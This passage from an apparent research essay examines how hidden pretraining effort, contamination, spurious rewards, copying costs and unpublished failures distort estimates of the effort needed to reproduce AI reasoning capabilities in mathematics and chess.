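Better preparation later improved the results. *ChessArena* (2025) describes teaching models the rules and tactics of chess through written discussions before reinforcement learning begins. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, compared several kinds of preparation. The strongest play came from fine-tuning a model to name the best move directly, although the model's stated reasoning often did not match its move. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves gave similar strength with more consistent reasoning. Their 7-billion-parameter model surpassed the leading open reasoning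 models at chess. The effort spent on a reproduction is therefore only an upper limit on what a domain requires, since a better recipe may need less.

### Effort inside the starting model

The chess results illustrate the main objection to this method. A reproduction's published budget covers only the last stage of training, while the starting model may already contain years of work on the domain. The $42 budget for the mathematics run excludes Qwen's pretraining and DeepSeek's work on the model that supplied the answers for distillation, both of which the run depended on.

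In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way on the same mathematics problems. Qwen improved substantially on both simple and complex tests. Llama improved only slightly, and got worse on some tests. It often began with an empty answer and then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The domain and the visible effort were the same, so the difference must come from the starting models. Mathematics would therefore look easier to improve in a study that used only Qwen than in one that used only Llama.

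Simply adding hidden effort to visible effort would not predict this result. If returns diminish, the model with more earlier training should gain less from the same extra work. Earlier training seems instead to make later training more productive. A formula that allows for this is

g = θ·H^μ·e^λ

where H is the hidden effort in the starting model, e is the visible effort of the reproduction, and μ measures how strongly the first helps the second. If μ is 0.5 and the starting model contains 16 times as much mathematics as chess, the same reinforcement learning will produce four times the gain in mathematics, even if the two domains are equally difficult.

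### Gains from random rewards

Some reproductions on Qwen improved even when the training signal contained no information about mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Most of the apparent gain from training therefore seemed to come from something already in the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Llama and another open model, OLMo2, improved little or got worse under random rewards.

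The gains may have looked larger than they were. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what careful prompting achieves without training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a commentary on the paper, notes that critics put the model's starting score at about 64.3%, not the 49.4% the paper reported. If that figure and the paper's post-training scores are correct, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2. Random rewards then produce less than half the gain of correct rewards, instead of almost three-quarters.

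Contamination could explain much of what remains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, it completed none of the problems and answered only 2% correctly.

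Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen recall answers it had memorised. The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because long arithmetic is a different skill from competition mathematics, and a model may have fewer useful habits for arithmetic that random rewards could strengthen.

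This matters for the cheap mathematics reproductions because their starting model is also a Qwen model and their main scores come from AIME 2024. In the same audit, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem and completed 6 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems word for word, but none of the AIME 2025 problems. The audit did not include the smaller distilled model, so it is unclear how contaminated that model is. Scores on problems written after it was trained would be better evidence of how much the $42 reproduction improved it.

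Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that random rewards activate memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards* instead points to a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far each step can change the model, which can strengthen behaviours from pretraining even if the rewards are uninformative. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), training of this kind mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

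*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) measured the effect of earlier training more directly by comparing two versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate stages. One version came from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. The other had received 5 billion more tokens, about 0.1% of that total, in mid-training, an extra stage on selected text between pretraining and post-training. Both versions then learned from the same recorded answers with the same random rewards, but their results differed because the mid-training had changed how the model responded to later training.

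### Attempts to equalise earlier training

If hidden effort causes the gap between Qwen and Llama, training Llama on more mathematics before reinforcement learning should close it. Wang and colleagues tested this by continuing Llama's training on 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, and then on 20 billion tokens with more worked solutions. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average score on four main mathematics tests rose from 10.6% to 23.5% before any reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the best version performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B, so Llama's original weakness came mostly from its earlier training.

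The quality of the text mattered as well as the amount. Twenty billion tokens from one collection of mathematical web pages made reinforcement learning much more effective, while the same amount from another collection improved it only marginally. Token counts are therefore an imperfect measure of hidden effort, as trajectory counts are of visible effort.

Matching the models' starting scores would not have equalised them either. In another experiment, versions of Llama trained on an extra 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mathematics scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token version did better afterwards. The additional 30 billion tokens had prepared the model for reinforcement learning in a way that ordinary tests did not detect. Train-before-test might reveal such differences if the shared training was long enough.

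The experiment shows how much training was enough to bring Llama level with Qwen, but Qwen's developers may have used more or less. That amount also excludes the effort that went into other models the experiment relied on. A larger Llama model cleaned up the web pages, and stronger reasoning models wrote some of the worked solutions. The experiment also did not compare domains. To do that, researchers could give one base model equal amounts of extra text on, say, mathematics and law, then apply equal reinforcement learning in each domain. The difference in gains would still depend on what the base model already knew, but this would matter less as the researchers increased the amount of extra text.

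When researchers train a model from scratch, they know most of the effort that went into it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a chess model whose vocabulary has only 81 symbols, for pieces, squares and special moves. The researchers control every stage of training: they pretrain the model on human games, fine-tune it on generated examples of reasoning and then apply reinforcement learning to puzzles. Researchers could compare chess with a second game, with almost no hidden effort, by repeating this process with the same number of positions at each stage. The result might not apply to general models, which can also draw on what they have learned in other domains.

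### Copying, delay and missing failures

Even if a reproduction's effort were fully documented, we could not infer the effort behind the original from it, because a team that copies a capability knows from the start that it is possible and often knows roughly how to achieve it. The laboratory that first developed the capability had to find out which methods work, and most of its experiments may have failed.

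Suppose that every experiment costs $1 million. In domain A, the first laboratory succeeds on its second attempt, while in domain B it needs 20 attempts. Discovery costs $2 million in A and $20 million in B, but a team that copies the successful experiment pays $1 million in either domain. The domains would look equally difficult from the reproductions alone, although discovery cost ten times as much in B.

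Distillation further lowers the cost of copying, because a stronger "teacher" model supplies worked solutions that the team would otherwise have to commission or find by trial and error. But the teacher must already be good at the task. For terminal work, Zou and colleagues could use DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which completed half of a sample of their tasks. A team working on household robots could not simply get thousands of successful demonstrations from a stronger model. The same visible budget would therefore achieve less, and the shortage of teachers would look like intrinsic difficulty.

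The delay before open models match closed ones depends on all of these influences. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepScaleR passed its AIME 2024 score in February 2025, so the delay on that contest was about five months. A longer delay in another domain could mean that the work was harder, that fewer people attempted it or that no suitable teacher model was available. The lack of a teacher is a likely cause in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's restrictions on access to Claude Mythos Preview also made the model harder for outsiders to copy.

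The same delay can also correspond to different gaps in ability. An open model six months behind closed models trails them by 1.5 doublings if their time horizon doubles every four months, but by only 0.3 doublings if it doubles every 20 months. Comparisons should therefore include both the delay and the remaining gap in ability.

Failed reproductions tend to go unpublished, so the published record understates the cost of success. A team that spends its budget without matching the closed model has little to announce, and it may not know whether the domain, the recipe or a programming error was to blame. If ten teams each spend $100,000 in each of two domains, and eight succeed in the first but only two in the second, every published success will show a cost of $100,000. With the failures included, the average cost per success is $125,000 in the first domain and $500,000 in the second.

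The choice of starting model adds to this bias. Wang and colleagues note that successful reproductions of reasoning training on smaller models overwhelmingly used Qwen, while teams using Llama had struggled. An analyst who collected only the successes would overestimate how well such training works on other models. A funder could reduce both biases by giving several teams in each domain the same starting models and budgets, and requiring them to publish their results whether or not they succeeded.
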